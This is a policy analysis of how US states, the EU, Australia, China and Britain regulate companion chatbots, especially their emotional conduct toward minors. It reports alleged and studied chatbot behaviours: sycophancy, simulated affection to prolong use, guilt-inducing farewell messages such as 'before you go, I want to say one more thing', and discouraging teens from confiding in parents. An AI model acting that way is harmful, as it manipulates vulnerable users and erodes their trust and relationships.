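The FTC had not published its report by June 2026 and does not appear to have done so since. In *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, Miller and Swift (2026) report that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the study could give legislators the evidence they need and would inform the FTC's own enforcement. Ferguson also told MLex (2026) that he had limited the number of companies because he didn't want to describe an industry that had already changed.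 His concern is reasonable, because OpenAI, one of the seven companies, has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT since the inquiry began.

The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers. In *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (February 2026), Senators Scott and Gillibrand asked the FTC to examine the risks to older adults as well, citing the New Jersey man who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. On 30 September, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported a separate FTC investigation of these companies that concerns the risks of AI more generally.

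U.S. senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require operators to verify users' ages and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human. SB 1119 mostly governs how a child's companion behaves, rather than whether the child may have one. For adults, the GUARD Act would add little beyond age checks and notices.

Other federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and called for a national standard to override them. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, and under its terms the national standard should not override child safety laws. States therefore take less political risk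 when they protect only minors, which may be one reason so few of their rules on emotional content extend to adults.

Supporters of a national standard object that state laws are inconsistent. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much. The objection is weak for notices and crisis protocols, because the state laws are similar enough that an operator can adopt the strictest version everywhere. It is stronger for rules about minors, because a companion with good safeguards might satisfy California's "reasonable measures" requirement and still be "capable of" something Connecticut forbids.

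### Eight states sue OpenAI

States can also act without a new statute. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. All the suits rely on general consumer protection law (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed companion chatbot laws, but none of those laws was in force yet.

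The lawsuits concern emotional content more directly than most of the statutes do. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends. The states have yet to prove these allegations.

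The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, so a state could win without a ruling on how compassionate a chatbot may sound. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates, and those orders could still affect its tone. Some states also want limits on self-improving AI models, which has little to do with companionship.

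OpenAI replied that it already protects young users with parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate safeguards. It told Levy that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for purposes such as learning or productivity. Those figures are fair evidence against the idea that most teenagers treat ChatGPT as a friend, but not against the complaint about vulnerable users, who may be few yet talk to it for hours.

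The cases may never produce a judgment. In August 2026 Meta ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media with a settlement that covered nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add safety measures. Before most of the new statutes take effect, a similar agreement with OpenAI could change how the most popular chatbot responds to distress. It would not bind Replika or Character.AI, and OpenAI's spokesman said the company wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

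## Can a law forbid a chatbot to flatter a child?

New York will try to do so from 1 January 2027, when S9051B takes effect. The law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits operators from giving minors any of twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery. The law firm Fox Rothschild expected New York to be the first state to forbid such features outright. California's SB 1119 covers some of the same replies but requires only reasonable measures against them. In New York, an operator can't escape liability simply by showing that it trained and tested its chatbot carefully.

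### Why legislators passed it

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Gonzalez's memo on the bill describes chatbots that feign sadness when young users leave them, so that guilt keeps the child talking (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). De Freitas and colleagues found similar behavior when they said goodbye to companion apps.

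LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul, at the signing, shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, cited Adam Raine's death as a reason to override opposition from technology and business groups. Both the Assembly and the Senate passed the bill unanimously.

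These deaths are a good argument for banning replies that promote suicide, which the bill's main critics did not attack, but a weaker one for banning flattery. In the trial where a flattering chatbot made people less satisfied with their social lives, the effect was small and the participants were adults. Supporters could answer that flattery is hard to separate from attempts to build a relationship, because the model in the steering trial became far more sycophantic as researchers tuned it to seek a closer one.

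### The twelve features

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features. The table sorts eleven of them into seven groups and omits the twelfth, which lets the attorney general add more. Some of the doubtful cases come from the law's critics and commentators, and the other examples are invented.

| Group | What operators may not provide | A clear breach | A doubtful case |
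|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human or to feel | Replies suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character; deception about its being a machine | "I'm a real girl and I missed you." | Playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson |
| Relationships | Claims to have a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | "I'm your boyfriend." | "I'm your maths tutor." |
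| Opinions and appeals | Replies framed as the chatbot's own opinions or as emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | "I think you did a great job on that answer." |
| Flattery | Flattery or sycophancy | "You're cleverer than all your teachers." | "I'm proud of you for telling me that." |
| Feelings | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "Were you lonely last night?" | "That assignment sounds frustrating." |
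| Old disclosures | Use of health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | "Are you still fighting with your mum?" | A warning about a peanut allergy |
| Danger, secrecy and sex | Promotion of self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouragement to keep secrets, self-isolate or avoid help; sexually explicit material; engagement that overrides safeguards | "Don't tell your parents about us." | "Stay at home while you have flu." |

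The first rule would end most role-play for minors, because it covers characters as well as the chatbot itself. A chatbot that plays Lincoln presents itself as a human character, although it could still write a story about him. The statute's standard for deception is what might mislead even "credulous and unthinking minors", so a disclaimer that a sharp 16-year-old would notice may not be enough.

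A chatbot that says "I'm your maths tutor" arguably claims a professional relationship. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. This phrase is easy to avoid, since an app can offer help with fractions without calling itself a tutor.

The ban on opinions could backfire. The Business Council, a lobby group for New York employers, attacks the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) and gives "I think you did a great job on that answer" as one example of a remark the bill would prohibit. An operator could comply by deleting "I think". If a girl asks which of her two poems the chatbot prefers, it could reply that the second has the stronger ending. That makes the chatbot seem less like a friend, as the sponsors want, but it also makes a guess sound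 like a fact, and she may defer to it more.

Some manipulative replies would remain legal. In the farewell experiments, the message that kept people longest was "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It contains no flattery or opinion and barely any emotion. New York bans replies that optimise engagement, but only when they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. California's rule against discouraging breaks fits this tactic better.

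### "I'm proud of you for telling me that"

Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI policy, uses this sentence to show how unclear the ban on flattery is, because the sentence could be ordinary encouragement or a violation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Forum, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)).

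Suppose a 13-year-old tells a chatbot that her classmates bully her, and the chatbot praises her for confiding in it. Confiding something like this is hard, so the praise is deserved and isn't flattery in the usual sense of excessive or insincere praise. But S9051B doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, whereas SB 1119 at least refers to praise out of proportion to the context.

The sentence probably breaks the law anyway, for a different reason. Pride is a human emotion, and people are usually proud of someone they have a bond with, so the sentence suggests that the chatbot has feelings and a relationship with the girl. She would lose very little if the chatbot instead told her that it takes courage to talk about bullying and asked whether a teacher knows.

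The next question, "How are you feeling now?", is harder to judge. It is legal only if it doesn't go beyond a direct response to the child's message, which described events, not feelings. A cautious operator might block it. The Business Council warned that mental health check-in tools could no longer ask this, which seems correct when the child hasn't mentioned feelings. It also predicted that the law would prohibit "How can I help you today?", but that question isn't about emotions.

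If a boy writes "it will all be over soon", a careful listener would ask whether he is thinking of hurting himself. A court would probably accept that question as a direct response. New York's 2025 law, which S9051B leaves in force, also requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal messages. But an operator worried about penalties may still find it safer to send a hotline number without asking the question.

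Legislators made the problem worse by dropping a qualification. In a letter asking Hochul to veto the bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) quoted a narrower rule against prioritising flattery over the user's safety. The trade group thought even that rule was too vague. The enacted rule covers all flattery, including exaggerated praise for a six-year-old's drawing.

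Flattery is easier to recognise across many replies than in one. A regulator could submit a good essay and a bad one to the same chatbot a few hundred times each and compare the replies. If the chatbot called both brilliant, its operator could hardly argue that the praise was a matter of taste. The attorney general can make rules to carry out the law, and a test like this would give operators a clear standard to meet.

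### The peanut allergy

In the Forum's other example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The statute might bar the chatbot from using the earlier remark to warn the child. It makes no exception for safety or for the operator's good intentions.

The chatbot could partly solve this by mentioning the peanuts to everyone who asks about that bar. A parent could perhaps also record the allergy in the account settings, since the rule covers only information acquired from the user.

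A mental health warning is harder to replace. OpenAI's "safety summaries" carry signs of suicide risk from one conversation to the next. If a boy in New York hinted at suicide on Monday, the state's rule as written would stop OpenAI from using that hint on Wednesday. This would remove a safeguard from children like those whose deaths persuaded legislators to act. The model bill by Winters and colleagues avoids the problem by exempting the use of emotional information for safety, and New York could have done the same.

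The law restricts using sensitive information about a minor's health but not storing it, although LaCasse reports that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer keep such information. Brinsa notes that the law also leaves "session" undefined. If closing the app ends a session, the chatbot may have to disregard a personal remark the child made ten minutes earlier.

The phrase "matters personal to the user" is just as vague. It might include which sums a pupil got wrong last week, and CCIA argues that the bill would effectively eliminate tutoring that adapts to the learner. A court could well decide that arithmetic mistakes aren't personal in this sense, but operators have to choose what their software remembers before any court rules.

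There are good reasons to limit memory, but SB 1119's rule seems better than New York's because it lets parents decide. It leaves long-term memory off unless a parent switches it on, while New York gives parents no say.

### Which chatbots are covered

S9051B applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT clearly fits, so OpenAI loses the exemption it might claim under the 2025 law. The duty falls on whoever provides the chatbot to the user, so a shop or game studio that offers a licensed model through its own chat window is also an operator.

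Supporters intended the definition to be this broad. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* argues that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companion chatbots, and that those who start with homework and move on to personal subjects are more likely to treat the replies as advice from a friend. Usage surveys support the first point.

There are three exemptions. The first covers a business's internal systems. The second covers customer service, and the third covers efficiency, research or technical assistance, but both apply only to a chatbot that can't discuss anything else. Few language models would meet that condition if a court read it strictly, since a coding assistant would fail it by writing a birthday poem.

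The law doesn't exempt schools. The Business Council pointed out that the bill would cover a school district's reading assistant, and that losing such tools would hurt pupils whose families can't pay for private tutors. But the law bans twelve features, not the assistants themselves, and a reading assistant can do without nearly all of them. The objection is strong only against the ban on memory, because the assistant may need to know what the pupil struggled with yesterday.

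Dedicated companions face something closer to a ban. The Forum points out that New York's 2025 law made unprompted emotional questions one of the defining traits of an AI companion, and that a year later the state classed the same questions as unsafe for minors. An app that meets the 2025 definition can't legally serve a child in New York unless its operator stops it from asking those questions.

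### Every user is a child until an age check

An operator may provide the restricted features only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't one. An operator that has never checked fails the second condition, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. The first condition therefore adds little to the second, but the two are compatible, despite the Business Council's complaint that they contradict each other.

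Users can't pass the age check by ticking a box to say they are over 18, although an operator may believe someone who says they are younger. The approved methods come from an earlier New York law on addictive social media feeds. According to the source list in Brinsa's article, the attorney general released final rules for that law in 2026. Where such rules are not yet in force, operators must offer at least two methods, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it.

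Adults will notice this law more than its title suggests. If a widower in Albany hasn't been through an age check, his chatbot is not allowed to say that it is fond of him, tell him which of two ties it prefers, or bring up his wife's funeral the day after he mentions it. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), operators can either remove the restricted features for New York users or establish that the people who want them are adults.

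How much trouble the age check causes depends on which methods the state accepts. OpenAI already uses software that estimates a user's age, and if the state accepts it, many adults may never have to do anything. Otherwise, they will have to prove their age to get a chatbot that gives opinions. The deletion rule reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because a company still has to collect the information first. Some people choose a chatbot because they don't want to identify themselves to anyone, and they may have to settle for the child's version.

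The law applies only within New York, so a girl from Manhattan isn't covered while she visits her grandmother in New Jersey. Operators also need to know where each user is, or else apply New York's rules more widely.

### Penalties and the power to add features

Only the attorney general can enforce S9051B. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and the state can also seek damages, refunds and the operator's profits. A court could order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which might cost a large developer far more than the fines.

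The law doesn't define a violation. If every flattering reply counted separately, a thousand of them could cost $25 million. Since the offence is providing an unsafe feature to a user, counting users would make more sense.

The Forum also asks whether a single unexpected reply could make an operator liable, because the definition covers features that produce a forbidden reply "at any point" in a conversation. This is a real worry because language models are unpredictable. Operators could argue that the statute defines unsafe features as "design features", and that it is hard to attribute one strange sentence among a million ordinary ones to design. A court that accepted this argument would bring New York closer to California's standard of reasonable measures, but without California's audits of those measures.

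Legislators responded to some of the criticism by removing several provisions from the draft that the Business Council attacked. That draft barred chatbots from using "I" and "me", so a shopping assistant couldn't have said "I found three options for you." It also let families sue for punitive damages and, when a minor self-harmed, presumed that the chatbot was the cause. Dropping private lawsuits protects small companies from opportunistic claims, but under the final law a family can only file a complaint on the attorney general's website.

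The attorney general can add features to the banned list by regulation. Each must simulate companionship or a relationship, or deceive minors, so the Business Council exaggerates when it describes the risk to companies as unbounded. But "simulates companionship" could cover many features, from an avatar that cries to a cheerful voice. The advantage of this power is that if operators replace begging with the promise of one more thing, the attorney general could try to ban that too without waiting for legislators. But every later attorney general would have the same power, including any with strong views about which problems a chatbot should comfort teenagers about.

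### Should the law have been narrower?

CCIA asked New York to protect only children under 13, the age used in federal privacy law, because a 16-year-old uses the internet differently from a seven-year-old. That is true, but Sewell Setzer was 14 and Adam Raine was 16, so the change would have excluded the cases that prompted the law. Different rules for different ages would address CCIA's concern better, since a 17-year-old could probably cope with a chatbot that says it has a favourite poem.

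CCIA also warned that the law could push minors towards foreign or underground companions that ignore it. Some determined teenagers will find them, but most teenage users go to a few large services that have offices and bank accounts in the United States and will have to comply.

Both lobby groups wanted New York to wait until it had seen how its 2025 law worked. Legislators would have learned little about flattery or pleas to stay by waiting, because that law permits both. The Business Council also objected that an operator could be liable even if its chatbot disclosed in every conversation that it was an AI, and proposed making liability depend on actual deception. But people respond socially to machines they know are machines, so disclosure wouldn't prevent most of what the sponsors object to.

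The vagueness is a more serious objection, and Tech:NYC says it also raises First Amendment problems. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation applying the law to a specific product as of 30 October, and a few days later Brinsa still described a court challenge as a possibility. S9051B lets the attorney general issue rules before the law takes effect. The most useful rules would define flattery and a session, and specify whether a chatbot may remember that a child is in danger.

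## What rules have other countries made?

Since July 2026, China has forbidden operators to make users, both adults and children, emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot. No American state has gone that far. The European Union bans some manipulation of adults, but only when it is likely to cause significant harm. Australia and the United Kingdom have mostly regulated subjects such as sex and suicide, although Australian legislators recently turned to children's dependence on chatbots too.

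The table compares the rules on AI and online safety, leaving aside general consumer law.

| | What the rules can control in a reply | Do they limit manipulation of adults? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Manipulation, if it is likely to cause significant harm | Yes, above that threshold | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Australia | Sexual, violent and self-harm material that children might see | No | A$49.5 million under the current code |
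| China | Dependence, manipulation, obstacles to leaving, and a long list of political and moral subjects | Yes | 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), or closure of the service |
| United Kingdom | Illegal content and material harmful to children, on some chatbots | No | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |

### The European Union bans manipulation that does serious harm

Two bans in the EU's AI Act of 2024 could apply to a companion chatbot's replies, although the Act does not single out companion chatbots. Both bans are in Article 5, which prohibits a handful of AI uses outright, and both took effect in February 2025.

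The first ban concerns manipulation. A regulator would have to show that a system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that these appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must also have made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must have followed or been reasonably likely to follow. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the ban also covers systems that do so without being designed to.

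The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and oversees how countries apply them, issued guidelines on these bans in February 2025. In them, it recognised that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate those techniques highly. An operator that trained a companion to maximise engagement therefore couldn't escape the ban just because its system prompt didn't tell the companion to beg users to stay.

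Most complaints about companion chatbots would probably fail because they couldn't show significant harm. The Commission's guidelines count physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and how many people it affects. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may feel stress and discomfort, but the Commission doesn't regard that as significant harm.

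The test would easily cover a companion that manipulated someone into attempting suicide, but not one that kept a user chatting for another minute and a half, as the most effective farewell message did in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A regulator could argue that the harm builds up when a user gets such messages every night for a year, but no trial has yet shown this. Teo and colleagues conclude that the Act is a poor fit for companion chatbots, whose harms develop over time within a relationship, often without anyone intending them.

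The second ban forbids exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but the harm must again be significant. A lonely 14-year-old qualifies because of her age, and a man with dementia because of his disability. A healthy 45-year-old whose wife died last month probably doesn't qualify, because the guidelines leave troubles that can affect anyone, such as loneliness, to the ban on manipulation. So the EU protects fixed groups here and largely rejects situational vulnerability. However, the guidelines don't bind judges, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law more broadly.

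### What European operators must disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires much less. Operators must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In July 2026 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the duty would begin on 2 August. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone several parts of the Act, but not this one.

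As in California, a company that openly sells an AI girlfriend could argue that the product is obviously an AI. Article 50 also requires organisations to tell people when they use an emotion recognition system, but the Act defines such systems as ones that rely on biometric data, such as a face or voice. A companion that infers sadness from typed words is not covered, even though the words may reveal far more than a face or voice would.

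Consumer law could cover some of the manipulation that the AI Act misses. A 2005 directive bans aggressive and misleading commercial practices, and Commission guidance from 2021 treats a person's choice to keep using an online service as a decision that the directive protects. A consumer authority could argue that a company breaks the law when its companion chatbot pressures a subscriber to stay, without proving significant harm.

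The Commission wants to update these rules with a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so operators are unlikely to face new duties for some years. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with an exception for 13- to 15-year-olds whose parents consent.

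### Italy used privacy law against Replika

The best-known European action against a companion app relied on data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italians' data. Asia Times notes that the authority was worried about minors and emotionally vulnerable users. Replika had no real age check. Children generally can't make a binding contract in Italy, so Luka couldn't use a contract with them to justify collecting their data. The authority suspended its order that June, on condition that Luka made changes.

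In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority announced its final decision to fine Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had given them an unclear privacy notice. Luka had also claimed to exclude minors without checking users' ages, and the checks it later added still had flaws. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

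None of these findings limited how affectionate Replika could be. Yet the original order led Luka to remove erotic role-play for users around the world, so a regulator can change a companion's replies without a rule about them. Privacy law is poorly suited to this purpose. A regulator can use it to shut down a whole service, but if an operator has proper consent and a clear privacy notice, its companion may still plead with adults every time they say goodnight.

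### Australia lets the industry write the code

In Australia, technology companies drafted the rules, and the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces them. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) describes nine industry codes, several of which affect chatbots. The Commissioner could register the codes only after deciding that they gave the community appropriate safeguards. The main rules for chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026.

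Fraser and colleagues consider this the most balanced of the systems they compared, because it combines the industry's technical knowledge with a regulator's power to enforce. They acknowledge that such close contact could lead the regulator to adopt the industry's point of view.

The codes cover pornography, extreme violence, and material that instructs people in self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. An operator must have qualified staff assess in writing how likely its chatbot is to produce such material, using a method it can defend. If the risk is high, the operator must use age assurance to keep children away from the material, and monitor how well this works. If the risk is medium, it can instead use safeguards against harmful replies, which it must test and update.

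The codes let operators choose their own method of age assurance and don't require government ID. Adults can still have sexually explicit conversations. The codes also don't restrict most emotional manipulation, so a companion could tell a 12-year-old "nobody understands you like I do" without producing restricted material. Fraser and colleagues point out that eSafety could issue guidance asking operators to consider unhealthy relationships in their risk assessments.

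Australia also regulates the websites and cloud services that distribute AI models, including Hugging Face, GitHub and Microsoft Azure. These distributors must require customers to follow Australian law and the code, enforce those terms, accept complaints and report to eSafety. This gives the regulator some influence over companions that people run at home, which American laws on operators don't cover. A distributor can stop offering a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

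The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million according to eSafety, or A$49.9 million according to Fraser and colleagues. It applies when a company disobeys a direction to comply with the code, so one bad reply wouldn't lead directly to a fine.

### What Australian enforcement has changed

In October 2025, before the chatbot rules took effect, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI requiring them to explain their safety measures. None of the four had meaningful age checks. eSafety also found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who mentioned self-harm to crisis support, and that Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff or moderators. It estimated from a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 that about 200,000 Australian children had used an AI companion.

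The questions alone had some effect. Character.AI, which was already ending open-ended chat for minors, introduced age assurance in Australia, while Chub AI withdrew from the country. Nomi promised better age checks. Chai replaced free chats with a paid subscription, which also brings in money and may not keep out a teenager with access to a bank card.

eSafety has tried to put pressure on other companies as well. In March 2026 it warned that it might make search engines and app stores block AI services that failed to verify ages, after a review found that more than half of the leading AI platforms had not publicly announced any steps to comply, LatestLY reports. These actions have concerned children's access to explicit or dangerous material. They give an adult no protection from a companion that makes him feel guilty about leaving.

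### Australia's new duty of care

Australia has since drafted a broader law. The "digital duty of care", which the government published in September 2026, would require online services to keep users safe as far as reasonably practicable. The law firm Mallesons explains that services would have to protect all users from serious harms, such as encouragement of suicide, but only children from a wider group of harms.

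Australia's lower house added chatbots to the bill on 28 October, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed concern about people who describe a chatbot as their best friend. The amendment, from the independent MP Kate Chaney, covers material or conduct that both simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). A warm reply alone would not be covered. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

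Australia's Parliament passed the law on 25 November, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The bill carried penalties of up to A$109.2 million (Mills, *AI Emotional Dependence Ban for Kids Passes in Australia*, 2026). The first powers to take effect let the Commissioner order the blocking of apps that make fake nude images, rather than regulate companion chatbots (Telecompaper, *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*).

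Critics called the plan for chatbots an "Orwellian" system of censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. That seems exaggerated if the final Act kept Chaney's wording, which doesn't forbid any opinion or subject. But someone would still have to decide whether a shy child's chatbot is replacing human friends or helping her cope without them.

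### China regulates dependence itself

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on humanlike AI in December 2025. It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules exempt services such as work assistants and educational tools if they don't involve such interaction, and that the rules probably don't apply to operators based abroad.

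The final rules are milder than the draft in some ways. The draft would have required a human moderator to step in when a user was in danger. The final rules require the operator to intervene, for instance by offering help, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have required separate consent before an operator trained its models on users' conversations (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final rules require this consent only for sensitive personal information.

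Article 8 contains the two rules most relevant to exploitation. One forbids operators from pandering to users so much that the users become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. The other forbids psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests.

Translators differ on what the first rule prohibits. According to Latham & Watkins and City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), an operator breaks the rule only if it causes dependence and also damages relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats either one as enough. Under the first reading, the rule might not protect a housebound widower who depends on his companion chatbot but has few relationships left to damage.

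Article 10 prohibits operators from making it a goal of their service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence, even if no damage results. A regulator could enforce this by examining what an operator rewarded in training, an approach broadly in line with Klenk's theory of manipulation.

Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking a command or typing a keyword. The service may not delay the user by carrying on the conversation. A chatbot that replied "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably break this rule, although New York would probably allow that reply even when the user is a child.

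In China, operators must also give users of any age a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent warning if they show signs of dependence. Users have a right to copy or delete their chat history. Where possible, operators must give notice before closing a service. For minors, the rules ban virtual partners and relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other emotional services.

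### The political controls in the same rules

Article 8 also bans companions from producing a long list of content, including material that harms China's honour or interests, violates "socialist core values", spreads rumours or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that contradict its own. If a woman's brother died when police broke up a protest and she blamed them, her companion could break the rules by agreeing with her.

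Operators' training data must conform to socialist core values. Operators must send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before they launch a companion or add related features, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that operators have submitted these assessments. Operators must also collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact, and keep records of activity on the service. This information helps a company respond to a suicidal user, but collecting it makes it harder to confide in a companion anonymously.

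Just Security points out that the safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence and covers it only indirectly, for example through data on how long people use the service. The state therefore requires operators to give more detailed evidence about their training data than about whether users can cope without their companion.

The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone's life or health has been harmed. The authorities' stronger power is to suspend a service or order the operator to stop providing it.

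### Companies closed companions before regulators asked

China didn't ban companions for adults, but its largest AI companies removed user-built characters from their apps. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, did the same around 15 July, after about ten days' notice. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) mentions the suspensions.

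*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Some people tried to recreate their companions by uploading old chats to other apps. Just Security reports that others lost characters modelled on dead relatives, and that some parents were relieved. Fu also reports that many people suspect the government wants women to have babies instead of virtual boyfriends. The rules don't give this reason, but the suspicion shows how hard it is to trust a state's motives when it regulates people's relationships.

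The companies may have overreacted because the rules leave them to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction. If they guessed wrong, the authorities could close the service, so removing the characters was safer. Smaller apps kept running, and users who moved to them may have less protection than before.

ByteDance sent its Doubao users to Maoxiang (known in English as Catbox), another of its apps, which specialises in AI characters. In minor mode, Maoxiang offers only four characters, all teachers or tutors. But its July privacy policy stated only that it "may" verify ages, and children can get around checks by using an adult's identity or phone number. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that officials had already summoned the app's operator in April for failing to label AI-generated content effectively.

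Shanghai's internet regulator also reported removing more than 14,000 user-built companion chatbots in a campaign against "chaos in AI applications", according to Maynard. The total doesn't show how many manipulated users and how many were obscene or politically unwelcome, so it is poor evidence that the campaign protected anyone from exploitation.

### Britain covers some chatbots but not others

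The British government introduced the Online Safety Act to Parliament before ChatGPT existed, and designed it mainly for services where people post things for one another. Ofcom, the communications regulator, says the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its characters or output with other users, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. Character.AI meets the first condition because people publish characters there, and ChatGPT meets the second when it searches the web. The rules for services that produce their own pornography exclude text, so a companion that exchanges only written messages with one person at a time may fall outside the Act, even if they are erotic.

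Services that the Act covers must deal with illegal content. If children are likely to use them, they must also deal with legal material that is harmful to children, such as encouragement of self-harm. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the duty to deal with illegal content can protect adults from it too. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, which runs an AI companion service, over its age checks for pornography.

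The British government said in February 2026 that it would "shut a legal loophole" by making all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). In March it began a consultation on children's lives online that includes chatbots. Closing the loophole would bring one-to-one companions under the Act, but it would not stop them from sending legal messages such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" For adults, consumer law is more promising. Since April 2025 the competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their turnover for aggressive commercial practices, which include using undue influence on customers.

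### Protecting adults without controlling opinions

Only China has a rule that clearly forbids a companion chatbot from begging a bereaved 45-year-old to stay every time he says goodnight. In the EU, a regulator would have to prove significant harm or persuade a court that the pleading was an aggressive commercial practice. Australia's codes and Britain's Online Safety Act wouldn't protect him unless the chatbot also did something like encouraging suicide.

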